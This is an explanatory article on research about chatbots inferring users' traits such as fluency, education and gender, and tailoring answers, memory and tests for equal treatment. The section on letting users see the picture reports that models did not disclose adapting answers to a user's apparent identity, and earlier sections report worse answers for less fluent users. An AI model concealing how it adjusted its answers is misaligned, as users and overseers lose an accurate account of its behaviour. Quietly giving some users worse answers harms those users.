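*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) provides more recent evidence on fluency. The researchers had a language model translate real Chinese requests into English of varying quality, then tested 34 open models on 5,000 of the translations. They scored aspects of each request, such as its content, vocabulary and spelling, from 1 to 4. Each extra point was associated with an answer scoring 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. For comparison, making a model ten times larger added about 0.21 points.

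The models may not have judged these users. A vague request contains less information, and some of the translations probably lost part of the original meaning. Another language model graded the answers, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's. But whatever its cause, the disadvantage is real for these users, who may be using a chatbot precisely because they find English difficult.

Models can also adapt too little. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (2026) tested whether models adjust how they mix two languages to suit the user. Two of the models, EXAONE and Qwen, responded almost identically to people with limited, working and native proficiency in their second language. So a model may give a less fluent person a worse answer without making it easier to read.

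### One question for two readers

Suppose that a nurse and a man who left school at 14 both take blood-pressure tablets, and both ask a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. These invented answers suit the two readers but have the same content:

| Point | For the nurse | For the man |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and blunt the effect of antihypertensives. | Ibuprofen can push your blood pressure up and make your tablets work less well. |
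| Kidneys | With ACE inhibitors or diuretics, it also increases the risk of kidney injury. | With some of these tablets, it can also hurt your kidneys. |
| Alternative | Paracetamol is usually preferable for occasional pain. | Paracetamol is usually a safer choice for a headache. |
| Next step | A pharmacist can check the combination. | A pharmacist can check your tablets for you. |

A worse answer for the man would be "Don't take ibuprofen. Ask your doctor." It is safe and easy to read, but it leaves out the reason and what he can take for his headache instead. "One tablet won't hurt" would be worse still, because it may be false for him.

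The content of an answer should differ if the relevant facts do. If the man says he has kidney disease, he needs a stronger warning about ibuprofen. His schooling is no reason for one, because it doesn't change what the drug does. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its instructions for testing models, which are to keep any details medically, technically or pedagogically relevant to a request and remove those that merely indicate the person's demographic group or status.

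By this standard, a chatbot could reasonably mention a cheaper connecting flight to Hawaii before a direct one if the user is short of money. It should not deny that direct flights exist, or shorten a holiday whose length the user has already chosen.

Keeping the content the same also makes mistakes less harmful. If the chatbot wrongly infers that the nurse is uneducated but only simplifies its wording, she loses nothing important. But if it also leaves out the risk to the kidneys, she may never notice, because people can't easily tell what a chatbot has left out.

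### Letting users see and correct the picture

Users cannot reliably find out what a chatbot has assumed about them by asking it. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) cites earlier work in which models did not report adapting their answers to the user's apparent identity. Chen and colleagues therefore built a dashboard that showed the probes' readings beside the chat. Users could set an attribute themselves and have the answer rewritten.

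They tested it with 19 people, mostly students and researchers. After six turns, the readings of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, well below the probes' scores on invented conversations. Across all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

Participants strongly wanted to see the dashboard's readings, and nearly half used its controls to find biased answers. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male. This got around the bias without removing it, and she had to misdescribe herself. Another participant pointed out that a poor person might be uncomfortable marking their own status as "low".

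Editing the attributes a chatbot infers about a user can still give people what they want. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses because the chatbot had misidentified him as a woman, and he would have been happy with conventional advice for men. But if edits are as imprecise as in the experiment by Holmov and colleagues, correcting one attribute could change others without the user knowing.

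Current chatbot platforms have memory pages where users can read and delete what the system has stored about them, according to *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026). But a stored memory is different from an inference. If someone asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, the system may store that request, and could also infer something about their health and their relationship with their manager. Deleting a memory that mentions Melbourne would not stop a model from inferring the city again from a remark about hook turns.

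Monteiro and colleagues studied how people feel about such inferences by building a tool that drew them from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users. Participants considered 77% of the 215 inferences accurate and were mostly curious about them, though 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Some errors came from taking things out of context. For example, one participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool treated a detail in it as a fact about that participant.

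Participants wanted to correct wrong inferences, but some accurate ones bothered them too. Of the 166 they judged accurate, they thought 23 were not useful for the system to know. Their comfort also depended on who would use the information. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.75 for the chatbot's own provider, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. A delete button doesn't let people keep an inference to get better answers while barring advertisers from using it. This limitation matters more now that OpenAI has introduced advertisements based on what people discuss with ChatGPT.

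### Asking instead of guessing

A chatbot could avoid many wrong guesses by asking. Litvak and Liu mention STaR-GATE, a method that trains models to ask questions that draw out missing information about a user. It helps to ask what kind of answer the person wants. "Would you like the short version or the details?" works for both the nurse and the man. "How educated are you?" is intrusive, and the answer wouldn't show what either of them knows about ibuprofen.

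Questions to the user can be unnecessary, as some of CollabLLM's were, and the replies can be misleading, as students' replies to their tutors were. If knowing more about the user would change only the wording of an answer, it may be best to answer plainly and offer more detail. Asking whether the user has kidney disease, for example, is more worthwhile because the reply could change the content of the answer.

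Personalising a chatbot with information that people volunteer can change how they use it. In a five-day experiment with 992 people, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (*Tailored to you*, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with one personalised using earlier conversations and one personalised using survey answers. People with the personalised chatbots sought advice and shared information differently from those with the ordinary one.

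### Limiting what a chatbot remembers

Memory can make answers worse even when the stored facts are true. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) gave 15 models user profiles, then tested how well they understood emotions in situations where the profile should have made no difference. The results changed significantly for 11 models, and nearly all of those did worse. In *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), language models taught facts to smaller models playing the users. The simulated users' accuracy was 10.5% lower on average when the teacher had the user's personal history. Real learners might notice mistakes that a small model accepts.

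These results are a reason to use a memory only where it helps. *ConMem* (2026) tests this by comparing an answer written with a particular memory to one written without it. A change counts as useful if it is relevant, supported by the user's history and no broader than that history justifies. It counts as a risk if it rests on an unsupported or overgeneralised claim, or invades the user's privacy. For example, knowing that someone is vegetarian would help with a question about recipes but not with one about tax.

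Developers could also let memories expire, since *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) notes that existing memory systems tend to keep what they have stored. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) shows that an outsider can recover information about a user from an agent's choices, so hiding the stored records is not enough to keep that information private. For example, if an agent only books step-free hotels, an outsider might guess that its user has difficulty walking. Making such choices less revealing could also make the agent less useful.

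Limiting a model's memory does not affect what it infers during the current conversation. After six turns, the dashboard's readings were mostly correct, with no record of earlier chats.

### Checking that answers stay equal

Testers can look for unequal answers without knowing a model's internal state. They send the same request with different cues about the user, list the facts and options in each answer, and compare the lists. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) does this with eight combinations of age, gender and nationality, each placed before the same task. *MIRA* (2026) uses low-risk medical questions to check whether different users get comparable information for making their own judgement. Both versions of the ibuprofen answer would pass this check, but "Ask your doctor" would fail.

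A test of whether a model's answers depend on a person's race, gender or age is only fair if nothing else in the prompt changes. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 9,450 prompts describing people who differed in these traits. In 91% of the groups of prompts that should have differed only by race, other wording also differed, which could have caused differences in the answers.

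*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) found that memories about a user's politics or preferred outlets changed which outlets AI agents cited when they answered questions using news sources. The content of these memories mattered, not just the presence of added text, because an irrelevant memory about houseplants made no detectable difference.

Making the cues realistic is harder. Holmov and colleagues trained probes to read Llama's representation of the user, using requests that stated the user's attributes outright, as many such tests do. The probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar requests but only 0.43 on natural conversations. A model seems to represent what it has been told about a user differently from what it has inferred, so a test in which the user says "I am an immigrant" may miss what happens when the only clue is the user's English.
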